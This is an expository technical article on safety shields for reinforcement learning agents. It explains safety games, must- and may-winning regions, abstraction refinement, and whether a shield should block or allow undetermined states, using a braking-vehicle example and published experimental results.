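# How a shield should treat states not yet proven safe or unsafe

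## Shields, safety games and the three verdicts of an unfinished refinement

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a runtime component that restricts or replaces a learning agent's actions so that a safety specification holds. The agent learns by trial and error which actions bring a high reward, and some errors may do harm. Designers can penalise unsafe actions during training, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this does not guarantee the trained agent will never choose one. Shielding enforces safety separately from learning. An engineer specifies what must never happen and supplies a model of how the environment can behave. An algorithm then computes which actions could lead to a violation, and the shield blocks them during and after training. Roderick Bloem and others introduced the idea in 2015 for reactive systems,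 which respond continually to their surroundings. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted it to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*.

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield maps each state to a set of safe actions, and the agent picks one of them. A post-shield maps a state and the agent's chosen action to the action that is carried out, which is the agent's own choice if it is safe and a safe substitute if it is not. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a Python library that attaches both kinds of shield to standard training environments. The user decides how a post-shield picks the substitute, such as by always braking or by taking the safe action that the agent rates highest. Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Post-shielding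 works with any agent, even one that has finished learning, but overwriting the agent's choices can slow its exploration. Both kinds of shield depend on a correct division of actions into safe and unsafe.

That division is hard to make because an action can be unsafe before anything goes wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose level must stay below 100 litres. While the inlet valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in per second, and there may be no outflow. Once switched, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve at any level above 93 litres. Opening it at 94 would break no rule in that second, but six litres could flow in before the valve may close again, bringing the level to 100. An algorithm can find the 93-litre threshold only by looking ahead at every way the water level could change.

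### Safety games and the winning region

Looking ahead in this way amounts to solving a two-player game. Neis (2008) gives the standard definitions in *Solving Games Via Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*. A game has a set S of states, each owned by either the controller or the environment. The owner of the current state picks the next one from a non-empty set of successors, and the play goes on forever. In a safety game the controller wins if the play never leaves a set T of safe states.

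A state is winning if the controller has a strategy that keeps the play inside T whatever the environment does. Otherwise the state is losing, and the environment can force a violation from it. The set of winning states is called the winning region. A safe state can still be losing. For example, the thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) contains a game of eight states in which only two are unsafe but three are losing.

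The tool for computing the winning region is the controllable-predecessor operator. For a set Y of states, cpre(Y) contains the states from which the controller can make sure that the next state lies in Y:

cpre(Y) = {controller states with at least one successor in Y} ∪ {environment states with all successors in Y}

The winning region W is the largest set Y that satisfies Y = T ∩ cpre(Y), called the greatest fixpoint and written νY. T ∩ cpre(Y). An algorithm computes W by starting with Y = T, removing every state from which the controller cannot guarantee that the next state is in Y, and repeating this with the smaller set until nothing changes. After k rounds, the set contains exactly the states from which the controller can stay safe for k more moves. In a finite game, this process must stop, leaving exactly the states from which the controller can stay safe forever. Könighofer and colleagues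 compute the complement of W instead. Their algorithm starts with the unsafe states, keeps adding states from which the environment can force the play into the growing set, and takes time linear in the size of the game graph.

Once the algorithm has computed W, the shield permits an action if every state that can result from it lies in W, and forbids the action otherwise. A shield is sound if the shielded system never violates the specification, provided the model is correct. The more of the truly safe actions it leaves open to the agent, the more permissive it is, and a sound shield that permits only braking may be nearly useless.

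Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shield built from the winning region is sound and interferes as little as a sound shield can. Each action it forbids would, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, create a real chance of a violation that no later behaviour could remove. Both results are relative to the model. If the real environment departs from the model, their construction counts the play as a win for the controller, so the proof doesn't cover what happens next. If the model is coarse, even the minimally interfering shield may forbid many actions that are actually harmless.

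### A vehicle in front of a wall

A small game illustrates the definitions. A vehicle is at distance d from a wall, where d is a whole number from 0 to 7, and moves at a speed v from 0 to 3. In each step the controller picks a next speed v′ that differs from v by at most 1, and d becomes d − v′. A negative d is a crash, and a crash is permanent. The environment has no moves of its own, which simplifies the arithmetic without changing the method.

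Under maximum braking, the vehicle's speed drops from v to v − 1, v − 2 and so on down to 0, and it covers a distance of v(v − 1)/2 before stopping. A state is therefore winning exactly when d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. Of the 32 states, 28 are winning. The four losing states are distance 0 at speed 2 and distances 0, 1 and 2 at speed 3.

Suppose the vehicle is at distance 4 with speed 2 and the agent picks speed 3. The vehicle moves to distance 1 and has not crashed, but its lowest possible speed in the next step is 2, which takes it into the wall. A shield built from the winning region therefore permits speeds 1 and 2 here and forbids 3, one step before the crash would happen.

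### Abstract states and the two approximations

A game of 32 states needs no simplifying, but realistic games are far larger, and solvers make them manageable by grouping states. An abstract state is a set of concrete states that the analysis treats as one, and an abstraction is a division of the whole state space into abstract states. Walker and Ryzhyk's *Predicate Abstraction for Reactive Synthesis* gives an example from the automatic construction of device drivers, in which the state consists of three 32-bit numbers and a busy flag. Two yes-or-no questions, such as whether the requested value equals the one in the data register, divide that enormous space into four abstract states.

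The drawback is that an abstract state may contain both safe and unsafe concrete states, so we need two versions of the predecessor operator. For a set U of abstract states, let U↓ be the set of all concrete states inside them.

cpre-must(U) = {abstract states a with a ⊆ cpre(U↓)}

cpre-may(U) = {abstract states a with a ∩ cpre(U↓) ≠ ∅}

The must version includes an abstract state only if the controller can force the play into U↓ from every concrete state in it, while the may version needs only one such concrete state. In *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)*, Jacobs, Könighofer and colleagues (2016) describe the difference in terms of the details that the abstraction leaves open. The must version settles them in favour of the environment, and the may version settles them in favour of the controller. The true set cpre(U↓) always lies between the two.

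Running the greatest fixpoint with each operator gives two regions. The must-winning region under-approximates the winning states, so every concrete state in it is winning. The may-winning region over-approximates them, so every concrete state outside it is losing. An abstract state that is may-winning but not must-winning is undetermined. The safe set T must also be under- and over-approximated if some abstract state contains both safe and unsafe states.

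The vehicle's abstraction groups the distances in pairs, {0,1}, {2,3}, {4,5} and {6,7}, and keeps the speed exact and the crash state separate. This gives 16 abstract states besides the crash.

The must computation starts with all 16 abstract states. The first round removes {0,1} at speed 2 and {0,1} at speed 3, because every move from distance 0 at either speed crashes. The second round removes {2,3} at speed 3, because every move from there either crashes or ends in one of the two abstract states already removed. The third round removes nothing, leaving 13 abstract states, which contain 26 concrete states.

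The may computation removes only {0,1} at speed 3, where both distances lead straight to a crash. It keeps {0,1} at speed 2, because a vehicle at distance 1 can slow to speed 1 and then stop. It also keeps {2,3} at speed 3, from which the vehicle can brake into {0,1} at speed 2. The verdicts are these:

| Speed | {0,1} | {2,3} | {4,5} | {6,7} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | winning | winning | winning | winning |
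| 1 | winning | winning | winning | winning |
| 2 | undetermined | winning | winning | winning |
| 3 | losing | undetermined | winning | winning |

The analysis proves 26 states winning and 2 losing, and leaves 4 undetermined. These 4 form two pairs, each with one state that is actually winning and one that is actually losing. At speed 2, distance 1 is winning and distance 0 is losing. At speed 3, distance 3 is winning and distance 2 is losing.

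An undetermined abstract state need not contain any losing state. If the distances are grouped in fours instead, as {0,…,3} and {4,…,7}, the analysis proves only 20 concrete states winning and none losing, and leaves 12 undetermined. The group {4,…,7} at speed 3 is undetermined, although all four of its states are winning. From distance 4 the vehicle can brake safely to distance 2 at speed 2, but that state now shares its group with distance 0 at speed 2, where a crash is unavoidable. The verdict therefore reflects the coarseness of the grouping rather than the danger of the states.

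de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan, in *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games*, put this in general form. In an abstract game either the controller has a strategy that is certain to work, or the environment has one, or each side may be able to win. In the last case the abstract game is compatible both with a more detailed game that the controller wins and with another that the environment wins. The division also turns up well away from finite graphs. *Temporal Logic Control for Stochastic Linear Systems using Abstraction Refinement* (2014) applies it to polytopes, flat-sided regions of a continuous state space. The method there rejects a polytope only if the goal would be out of reach even with both players cooperating, and what it can neither accept nor reject stays undecided because the abstraction is too coarse.

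Many shield constructions compute only the must side and treat every other state as losing. In the water-tank game, Alshiekh and colleagues note that the tank might escape a failure that their shield guards against, but the abstraction cannot rule the failure out, so the shield has to block the action. Computing the may side as well distinguishes states that are really lost from states that the model is too imprecise to classify.

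### The refinement loop

A finer abstraction can resolve an undetermined verdict, but refining everywhere would bring back the original state space. De Alfaro and Roy's procedure refines only where a verdict is missing. Neis presents the loop for safety games as follows.

1. Compute the must-winning and may-winning regions of the current abstraction.
2. If the initial state is must-winning, report that the controller wins. If it is not even may-winning, report that the controller loses. In both cases, stop.
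3. Otherwise pick an undetermined abstract state a at the border with the losing ones, meaning that from at least one concrete state in a the environment can force the play into the proven losing states in one move. (If the controller is the one to move, this means that all its moves lead there.)
4. Split a in two. One part takes all the concrete states of this kind and the other part takes the rest. Then go back to step 1.

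If the abstraction keeps safe and unsafe states apart, step 3 finds a candidate as long as anything is undetermined. If there were no candidate, the controller could stay in the may-winning region for one more move from every concrete state in it, and therefore forever. The whole region would then be winning, the must computation would have found it, and nothing would be undetermined. Both parts of the split are nonempty, because the first contains a concrete state by the choice of a, and the second contains the concrete state that made a may-winning.

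In the vehicle example, the loop must first split the pair {0,1} at speed 2. Every move from distance 0 at speed 2 is a crash, so this pair touches the losing states. The pair {2,3} at speed 3 does not touch them yet, because braking from distance 2 leads to distance 0 at speed 2, which still belongs to an undetermined pair. Splitting the speed-2 pair makes distance 0 losing and distance 1 winning, which gives 27 winning states, 3 losing and 2 undetermined. Every move from distance 2 at speed 3 now leads to a proven losing state, so the loop can split that pair too. The final count is 28 winning states and 4 losing, which matches the formula.

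Each split turns at least one undetermined concrete state into a proven losing one, so on a finite model the number of splits cannot exceed the number of losing states that the first pass left undetermined. The example has two such states.

*Counterexample-guided Control*, by Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar, presents an older alternative for games, which refines the abstraction after a failed attempt to control it. If the environment's winning play in the abstract game has no counterpart in the concrete game, the method uses that play to decide where to refine. According to Neis, the three-valued loop never needs a finer abstraction than this method to prove a property, while the counterexample-guided method may need more refinement. The three-valued loop is also useful for a shield because, whenever it stops, it provides a record of which states it has settled and which it has not.

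### Why splitting never withdraws a verdict

Later refinement by splitting never overturns such a map, which would otherwise be of little use. This follows from how the two regions arise.

The concrete states inside the must-winning region form a controlled invariant set, meaning that all of them are safe and that from each one the controller can ensure the next state is also in the set. Splitting abstract states does not change this, because it is a property of the concrete game. After a split, the same concrete states still make up a collection of whole abstract states, and this collection still passes the must test. Because the greatest fixpoint contains every collection that passes the test, the new must-winning region includes all of the old one.

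Losing verdicts also still hold after a split, for a similar reason. Suppose a concrete state lies in the may-winning region after the split. Every abstract state in that region contains at least one concrete state from which the controller can continue inside the region. Each of these concrete states also belonged to an abstract state before the split, and there it served equally well as the single witness that the may test requires. The state we started with was therefore already may-winning before the split, which means that a state proven losing before the split stays proven losing after it.

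de Alfaro and colleagues proved a much more general version, which covers a whole logic of game properties. Under their notion of refinement, every statement that was true or false before keeps its value, and the only possible change is from unknown to true or false.

The method depends on testing each abstract state against the union U↓. An apparently simpler method would draw a must-arrow from one abstract state to another if every concrete state in the source has a move into that one target. With such arrows, splitting can destroy a proof. The pair {0,1} at speed 1 is winning because the vehicle can stop, which takes it to {0,1} at speed 0. If that target is split into its two distances, no single safe abstract state is reachable from both members of the pair, so the arrow disappears and the pair is no longer proven winning, even though the vehicle can still stop. Single-target arrows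 are also less precise before any splitting. On the original pairs, they would prove only the 16 concrete states at speeds 0 and 1 winning, while the union test proves 26. De Alfaro and colleagues avoid the problem by letting a must-move lead to a set of abstract states, all of which then have to be winning.

### Why refinement stops early

On a finite model with unlimited time, the loop would settle every state. In practice it often stops sooner, most commonly because a synthesis solver only has to decide whether the controller wins from the initial state. If the vehicle starts at distance 7 and speed 0, the first pass puts the initial state in the must-winning region, so the solver stops before making any splits and leaves four concrete states undetermined. A controller that follows the winning strategy never has to enter those states, but a learning agent under a shield follows its own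 policy, which may well take it toward them.

Jacobs and colleagues describe a program of this type, Simple BDD Solver, which sorts states into winning, losing and unknown. It starts with only the state variables that the safety specification mentions, lets all the others change arbitrarily, and adds them back as needed. It stops once all initial states are winning or one is losing, without classifying the remaining unknown states.

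How much the method helps depends on the problem. *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)* (2015) reports that the team behind Simple BDD Solver did not enter the refinement variant that year because it was not competitive on the benchmarks. They entered it the following year. *The 3rd Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2016)* (2016) lists a configuration that over-approximates the winning region and a new one that approximates it from both sides. *The 5th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2018)* (2019) shows that both were still running in the 2018 contest. The case for abstraction is stronger in driver synthesis, where much of the state is data that hardly affects who wins. Walker and Ryzhyk solved driver synthesis games that could not be solved without abstraction or with simpler forms of it, and their abstractions had up to 2³³ states.

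At that size, time and memory become the limit. In the 2015 competition, 30 of the 250 test problems were not solved by any sequential solver within the time allowed. Shield synthesis has the same problem. Könighofer and colleagues say current methods can handle billions of states, and they expect real applications to need far more. Even a finished shield can be too large to store comfortably. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) is a tool that divides a continuous state space into cells, solves a safety game on them and records the permitted actions for every cell. It needs a second algorithm to compress the result into a decision tree.

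Solvers also save time by approximating the two predecessor operators. Walker and Ryzhyk start with a must operator that is too strict and a may operator that is too permissive, and make them more precise on demand. Every verdict stays correct, but the gap between the regions widens, so some states are undetermined only because the operators are still imprecise, even though the grouping is fine enough. For those states, the solver needs a more exact operator and doesn't need to split any groups.

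On an infinite model the loop may never end. An example is a system whose deviation x ≥ 0 from its set point doubles in every step, where every deviation of 1 or more is unsafe. Any deviation above zero grows until it is unsafe, so x = 0 is the only winning state. The loop starts with the interval from 0 up to 1 undetermined, and each split marks the upper half of what is left as losing. After k splits the interval from 0 up to 2⁻ᵏ is still undetermined, so the loop never isolates x = 0. Neis rules out such cases by requiring the game to have a finite family of regions that is closed under union, intersection, complement and the predecessor operator. Every finite game meets this condition, as do timed games, in which clocks measure the delays between moves.

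### Stopping inside a fixpoint

Everything so far assumes that the solver stops between rounds of the loop, with both regions fully computed. A time limit can also expire in the middle of a fixpoint computation, and the solver's intermediate result is then easy to misread.

The must computation begins with all safe abstract states and removes the ones that fail, so its set is too large until it finishes. After one iteration in the vehicle example, {2,3} at speed 3 is still in the set, although distance 2 is losing at that speed. From there, the vehicle survives the next step by braking to distance 0 at speed 2, but crashes in the step after that. One iteration shows only that the controller can stay safe for one more move. If a shield used this unfinished set as the must-winning region, it would let the agent enter a state from which no later intervention could save it.

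The may computation can safely be stopped early. It also shrinks from above, but it only has to give an upper bound, which it does at every step. Every abstract state it has removed so far is truly losing. When time runs out, a solver can therefore keep all the losing verdicts it has found, but it must discard the unfinished must computation and return to the must-winning region of the last completed round. That region is still correct, because splitting never withdraws a verdict.

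Some methods interrupt the fixpoint computation on purpose. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (2018) uses several layers of cells, from coarse to fine, and runs the safety computation one iteration at a time. The algorithm treats coarse cells that fail an iteration as only potentially losing and examines them again in a finer layer. Running the coarse layer to convergence first would keep only the coarse cells that form an invariant set by themselves, and would discard those that are safe only in combination with finer cells. The final controller still comes from the last round, when the computation across all layers has converged.

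## Counting undetermined states as unsafe, or as safe

A shield has to permit or forbid every action, so it needs a rule for actions that may lead into undetermined states. The two simplest rules fix the answer in advance. Blocking counts every undetermined state as unsafe, and allowing counts every one as safe. If post(s, a) is the set of states that can follow when the agent takes action a in state s, the rules permit these actions:

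block(s) = {actions a with post(s, a) inside the must-winning region}

allow(s) = {actions a with post(s, a) inside the may-winning region}

The true winning region lies between these two regions. A shield that blocks undetermined states therefore permits only truly safe actions, but it may also forbid some safe ones. A shield that allows undetermined states permits every safe action, but it may also let the agent into states from which no controller can rule out a violation.

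### Why blocking is sound

Let M be the set of concrete states in the must-winning region, which is a controlled invariant set.

Suppose a run has reached a state in M and it is the agent's turn. Because M is controlled invariant, at least one action has all its possible results in M. Blocking permits exactly these actions, so the agent always has a permitted action, and every permitted action keeps the run in M. If it is the environment's turn, all successors lie in M. By induction, a run that starts in M stays there forever, so it never violates the specification or reaches an undetermined state.

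*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same induction for shields that divide a continuous state space into a grid of cells. The argument holds when the run starts in M, the model covers everything the environment can do, and the must computation has converged. M doesn't have to be the largest controlled invariant set, so an engineer can stop refining at any point and still have a sound shield, though perhaps a very restrictive one.

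### Removing states until no dead end is left

The proof above doesn't cover the compromise of removing only the most suspicious undetermined states from the may-winning region, because the remaining region may not be controlled invariant.

The vehicle in front of the wall has two undetermined pairs, distances {0,1} at speed 2 and distances {2,3} at speed 3. Suppose the engineer removes the pair at speed 2 and keeps the pair at speed 3. A vehicle at distance 2 or 3 with speed 3 can at best slow to speed 2, which takes it to distance 0 or 1, and both of those states are now forbidden. The shield would let the vehicle into the pair at speed 3 and then have no action to permit, so the engineer must remove that pair too. Every remaining state then has a permitted action, and the result is the must-winning region.

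Removing one state can take away another state's last permitted action, so the algorithm must rerun the greatest-fixpoint computation from the smaller set. *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, 2022) describes this effect in a state space divided into squares, where a square left without a safe action also becomes unsafe.

The same problem arises when an engineer combines several shields. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) studies robots whose safety requirements change as they discover obstacles. The method computes one shield per elementary requirement in advance. At runtime it intersects the shields that currently apply, so the robot may take only actions that all of them permit. In some states, each shield may permit an action even though they have none in common, so the method repeatedly removes dead ends after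 the intersection. In the navigation experiments, the advance computation took a few minutes. Each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, and computing a new shield from scratch was up to five times slower.

Removing states can also leave none. Suppose one shield keeps the vehicle from crashing and another keeps it from ever standing still. Each is easy to satisfy alone, but together they allow no action at distance 0 with speed 1, where the vehicle would have to stop. Once that state is removed, a vehicle at distance 1 has no allowed action either, then one at distance 2, and so on. After eight rounds no state is left. This is correct, because a vehicle that never stops must eventually hit the wall.

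### Both rules on the braking vehicle

The vehicle example is small enough to count every error that the two rules make. The must-winning region contains 26 states. In each of them the agent can choose up to three next speeds, and 54 of these moves are truly safe. Blocking permits 50 of the 54. Allowing permits all 54 and another 4 that make a crash unavoidable, for a total of 58. The rules disagree about these eight moves:

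| Distance | Current speed | Chosen speed | Next state | Truth about the next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 | distance 1, speed 2 | winning |
| 6 | 2 or 3 | 3 | distance 3, speed 3 | winning |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 | distance 0, speed 2 | losing |
| 5 | 2 or 3 | 3 | distance 2, speed 3 | losing |

Each rule makes four errors, but the consequences are very different. From either losing state, the vehicle crashes within two steps whatever it does, so by the time the allowing shield has no action left to permit, it is too late to brake.

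How much harm blocking does depends on the task. Suppose the agent earns more reward the sooner it reaches distance 0. From rest at distance 6, the fastest safe sequence of speeds is 1, 2, 2, 1, which takes four moves. The second 2 comes at distance 3, where the shield blocks it, so the shielded vehicle needs five moves. From rest at distance 7, the fastest safe approach takes five moves with or without the shield, because the speeds 1, 2, 2, 1, 1 avoid every blocked move.

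These counts assume that the shield calculates the exact next state. Many shields instead store one list of actions for each abstract state and permit an action only if it is safe from every concrete state inside. In the vehicle example, this reduces the permitted moves from 50 to 46. One lost move goes from distance 1 to distance 0 at speed 1. It is harmless, but the shield blocks it because the same action causes a crash from distance 0, which belongs to the same abstract state. A vehicle that starts farther away can then never reach distance 0, and an agent rewarded only there would learn nothing useful.

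### Grids that are too coarse

Losses of this kind are severe in hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) builds shields for these systems by dividing the state space into equal cells. A cell counts as safe only if a single action leads from every state in it to safe cells. All other cells count as unsafe, so the method applies the blocking rule.

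If the cells are too large, the unsafe region can spread to include the system's starting state. The shield then has no safe strategy to offer, even if one exists. This happened in two case studies: cruise control, where a car must follow another without hitting it, and an oil pump, where a controller must keep the volume in a tank within limits.

| System | Cell width | Number of cells | Computing time | Result |
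|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 1 | 190,000 | 1 min 50 s | start counted as unsafe |
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 1.5 million | 13 to 36 min | shield found |
| Oil pump | 0.2 | 280,000 | 3 min 7 s | start counted as unsafe |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | 32 min to 5 h 23 min | shield found |

Halving the cell width in a d-dimensional state space multiplies the number of cells by 2^d, so making blocking less wasteful requires a rapidly growing number of cells. Brorholt's thesis concludes that, because memory is limited, the technique is most useful for state spaces with few dimensions and fixed bounds.

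A shield backed by a real proof takes even more computation. In another of the case studies, a player keeps a ball bouncing by deciding every 0.1 seconds whether to hit it, and a hit works only when the ball is at least 4 metres up. Brorholt and colleagues first analysed this game with JuliaReach, a program that computes a set guaranteed to include every state a system can reach. With 900,000 cells, it couldn't prove that any safe strategy existed. With 3.6 million cells and a time step of 0.002, it ran for 24.5 hours and still counted the starting state as unsafe. It found a shield only after they halved the time step, in a run that took 41 hours.

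They therefore replaced the guaranteed analysis with sampling. Their algorithm simulates every action from evenly spaced points in each cell and records which cells the simulations reach. With four points per dimension, it produced a shield on the finer grid in 19 minutes. It also produced one on the coarser grid, where JuliaReach had failed, in just over two minutes. They tested these shields with an agent that acted at random for a million episodes and saw no violation. With only two points per dimension on the coarser grid, however, they found an unsafe run.

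With sampling, the shield is no longer proven sound. It still blocks every cell that the game doesn't classify as safe, but the game omits any transition that no simulation produced, which treats unseen behaviour as impossible. In the study of a voltage converter, on a grid of 310,000 cells, sampling two points per dimension led to a shield. With three or four points, the algorithm found more transitions and counted the starting state as unsafe. The two-point shield had no violation in testing, so the extra transitions may have been harmless combinations that exist only at the level of cells, though testing alone can't prove this.

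### Choosing cells that fit the system

Changing the shape of the cells can help as well as making them smaller, as Brorholt and colleagues showed in 2024 with an object that circles a central obstacle. An object outside the obstacle stays at the same distance from the centre forever, so it is safe. The controller has only one action, which does nothing. On a grid of squares with sides of length 1, each square next to the obstacle contains some point that leads to an unsafe square, so the algorithm marks the whole square as unsafe. The marking spreads until it covers every square.

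The problem disappears if the grid uses the angle and the distance from the centre as its coordinates. An object then never leaves its band of distances, so no unsafe cell can affect a cell in another band. The algorithm marks the cells that touch the obstacle and stops immediately.

They obtained similar improvements for harder systems. For the bouncing ball, they replaced height with mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in the air. This reduced the grid from 520,000 cells to 650 and the computing time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds. A poor choice of coordinates can make the results worse. When they used energy and height without velocity, every cell became unsafe, because energy and height don't determine whether the ball is rising or falling.

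For a pole balanced on a moving cart, no suitable constant quantity was known. A grid of 30 by 30 cells gave a usable shield, but one of 20 by 20 had no safe cells. Brorholt and colleagues ran only three rounds of the computation on the smaller grid, which gave a rough outline of the region where the pole stays up for three steps. Like any unfinished must computation, this result would have been unsound as a shield, but they could use it to choose new coordinates. They then computed the full fixpoint in those coordinates, where 20 by 20 cells were enough for a usable shield.

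### What blocked actions do to learning

A shield can make learning faster as well as safer, because the agent spends less time on actions that end in failure. Alshiekh and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded agents in grid worlds, a driving task, a water tank and the submarine game Seaquest. The shielded agents did at least as well in every case. They reached the best policy considerably sooner in the water tank, while the shield made no difference to performance in Seaquest. The model of the grid worlds was exact, so the shield blocked nothing needlessly, and we can infer little from those results about shields that use a coarse model.

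Alshiekh and colleagues also showed that a learning algorithm that converges without a shield still converges with one. They treat the shield and the environment together as a single new environment with fewer actions. The agent then converges to the best behaviour in this new environment. If the shield blocks moves that the best safe policy needs, more training won't enable the agent to learn that policy.

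The 2024 experiments by Brorholt and colleagues give an idea of the possible loss. In one task, a satellite collects rewards by visiting destinations while avoiding obstacles. An unshielded agent scored 1.123. The score fell to 0.786 with a shield on the ordinary grid and rose to 1.499 with a shield on the angle-and-distance grid. The shield on the ordinary grid needlessly blocked a large area around the central obstacle, which probably explains part of the difference. It may not explain all of it, because each shield permitted some actions that the other blocked.

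It also matters whether the agent trains with the shield in place. In the 2023 cruise-control study by Brorholt and colleagues, an agent that was given a shield only after it had finished learning had an average cost of 11,371. An agent that trained under the shield had an average cost of 6,912, or 39% less. The shield kept interrupting the first agent because its plan relied on forbidden actions, while the second had learned a plan that worked within the restrictions.

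Blocking also prevents the agent from collecting evidence that a blocked action is harmless, since it never tries the action, and better training can't fix this. If the agent's own experience is the only source of the model, a harmless action can stay blocked because the agent never gets the evidence needed to allow it. This isn't a problem when an engineer supplies the model, because someone can refine it by calculation.

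### When behaviour outside the model counts as a win

Even a shield that blocks all undetermined states needs a convention for behaviour that its model excludes. Alshiekh and colleagues count it as a win for the shield. Their game keeps track of both the specification and the model, and its safe states are those in which

the specification still holds, or the environment has already broken the model.

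They merge all states of the second kind into one, which they call the paradise state. The controller wins any play that reaches this state, even if the play later violates the specification.

The game would be useless without this convention, even though it looks reckless. In the water-tank example, the model limits the inflow to 2 litres per second. If breaking this limit counted as a loss for the controller, the environment could win from any state by pouring in 50 litres at once. No state would be winning for the controller, so the shield would have no safe action to offer in any state.

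The convention assumes that the model is conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment can do. In that case no real run reaches the paradise state, and counting it as a win is harmless. If the assumption is false, the shield may fail. For example, if a faulty valve lets in 3 litres per second, the shield still permits the agent to open it at 93 litres, and the tank may overflow before the valve is allowed to close. The shield also stops protecting the tank after the environment first departs from the model, because every action in the paradise state leads back to it and is therefore permitted. The shield can detect this departure, so an engineer could use it to trigger an alarm.

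*Uppaal Coshy* lets the user choose the convention. Its grid must have bounds, but a bouncing ball can exceed any speed or height bounds the user picks. By default, the program reports an error when a simulation leaves the grid. The user can instead declare that leaving is always safe or always unsafe, or have the program determine this by testing sample states outside the grid. In the bouncing-ball example, counting the outside as unsafe produces a shield that forbids hitting a ball that is already fast. Counting it as safe produces a more permissive shield, and an agent trained under that shield had no violations in 10,000 test runs.

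The permissive setting is plausible here because a very fast ball is unlikely to come to rest, but the user has to supply that knowledge. The program treats everything outside the grid as a single cell that the ball never leaves, whereas a real ball soon falls back into the grid.

### Allowing untried actions while a model is being learned

If the agent starts without a model, the assumption behind the paradise state is false from the beginning. A model learned from experience contains only what has already happened, so at first it covers much less than the environment can do. Blocking everything the model doesn't cover would forbid nearly every action, so the agent could never learn more.

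*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that allows untried actions. The method builds a finite-state model from records of what the agent does and observes, then computes a shield from the model. It rebuilds both regularly during training. If the model has no transition for an action, the method adds one that leads to an extra state in which nothing bad can ever happen. An action with a known bad outcome stays blocked, even if its other outcomes are unknown.

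A single untried action can affect whether many states count as safe. Suppose every action the agent has tried in some state leads to a violation, and one action remains untried. The model treats that action as safe, so the state still counts as safe, and so may the states that lead to it. The shield will therefore let the agent enter the state, even though the untried action may also lead to a violation.

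The method also merges states of the model that seem to behave the same way, so that one bad experience can block similar actions elsewhere. The standard algorithm merges two states unless the data show a difference. Early in training there is little data, so it merges too many states and the shield blocks harmless actions. Waga and colleagues instead merge two states only if the agent has seen the same sufficiently long sequence of events from both.

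The shield is provably safe once the learned model abstracts the real system, meaning that the model has a matching path for every input sequence possible in reality and predicts the same output. No real run can then reach the extra safe state, so the guarantee begins only when the model has no gaps left for the allowing rule to fill. The proof also assumes that the actions of the agent and the environment together determine the outcome.

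It is hard to tell when training reaches this point. The learning algorithm is certain to find a correct model if its data include a particular set of informative sequences, but the shield may prevent the agent from ever producing some of them. Waga and colleagues argue that the shield still becomes safe in the limit, provided that the agent eventually tries every permitted action and the episodes are long enough to reach every state. They do not say how many episodes it would take before a user could rely on the shield.

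Many violations can occur before then. In a task where a robot must cross a small grid without touching the walls or another robot, unshielded agents averaged 6,996 training episodes with undesired behaviour. Dynamic shielding reduced this by about 20%, to 5,623. In a car-racing task, it reduced such episodes by about 77%. These reductions are useful for training in a simulator, but thousands of collisions would be unacceptable for most physical robots.

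Waga and colleagues also tested safe padding, an earlier method whose excessive caution can leave the agent unprotected. It counts a state as safe only if the agent stays safe after every possible action, so a single unsafe action makes the whole state count as unsafe. As a result, the method often finds no safe action, and the agent explores as if it had no shield. In car racing, dynamic shielding had about 70% fewer undesired episodes than safe padding.

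Allowing untried actions doesn't guarantee free exploration either, because merging states can still block useful moves. In the grid task, the final controllers trained with dynamic shielding completed 73% of their test episodes safely, compared with 80% for those trained without a shield, and they earned less reward. But in a taxi task, dynamic shielding raised the share of safe episodes from 57% to 100%.

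### Allowing first and blocking later

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar method for environments where the same action can have different outcomes by chance. The shield blocks an action if its probability of staying safe over the next two steps is less than 95% of the best available action's. At the start, the shield permits every action. After every 1,000 episodes, the method learns a new model from all the data so far and computes a new shield.

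During training, an action that the agent has never tried in a state counts as leading back to that state, and so as leaving the agent exactly as safe as before. In a safe state, the untried action therefore appears to carry no risk. The shield compares all other actions with it and blocks any whose known risk is above 5%. This can push the agent to avoid an action with a small known risk and take one whose risk is unknown.

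For the final shield, which stays in place after training, Tappler and colleagues propose the opposite rule. The shield assumes that an untried action leads to a violation, and blocks it. Exploration no longer matters at this stage, and a trained agent has less need for actions it never tried. This rule prevents the shield from treating a lack of data as evidence of safety. The shield still isn't strictly sound, because the probabilities in the model are estimates from a finite amount of data.

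Tappler and colleagues tested the method in 24 grid worlds with slippery tiles and pits. In one set, the safest route zigzags between pits, and at first the agents consistently fell in, with or without a learned shield. In the fourth-smallest of these worlds, the shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and the unshielded ones took about twice as long. In the largest world of another set, the shielded agents consistently found a good policy after about 18,000 episodes, while the unshielded ones still had not after 30,000. In a third set the shield made hardly any difference, perhaps because the pits were farther from the best routes. Tappler and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot enforce absolute safety, because the agent has to experience some violations before the model can include them.

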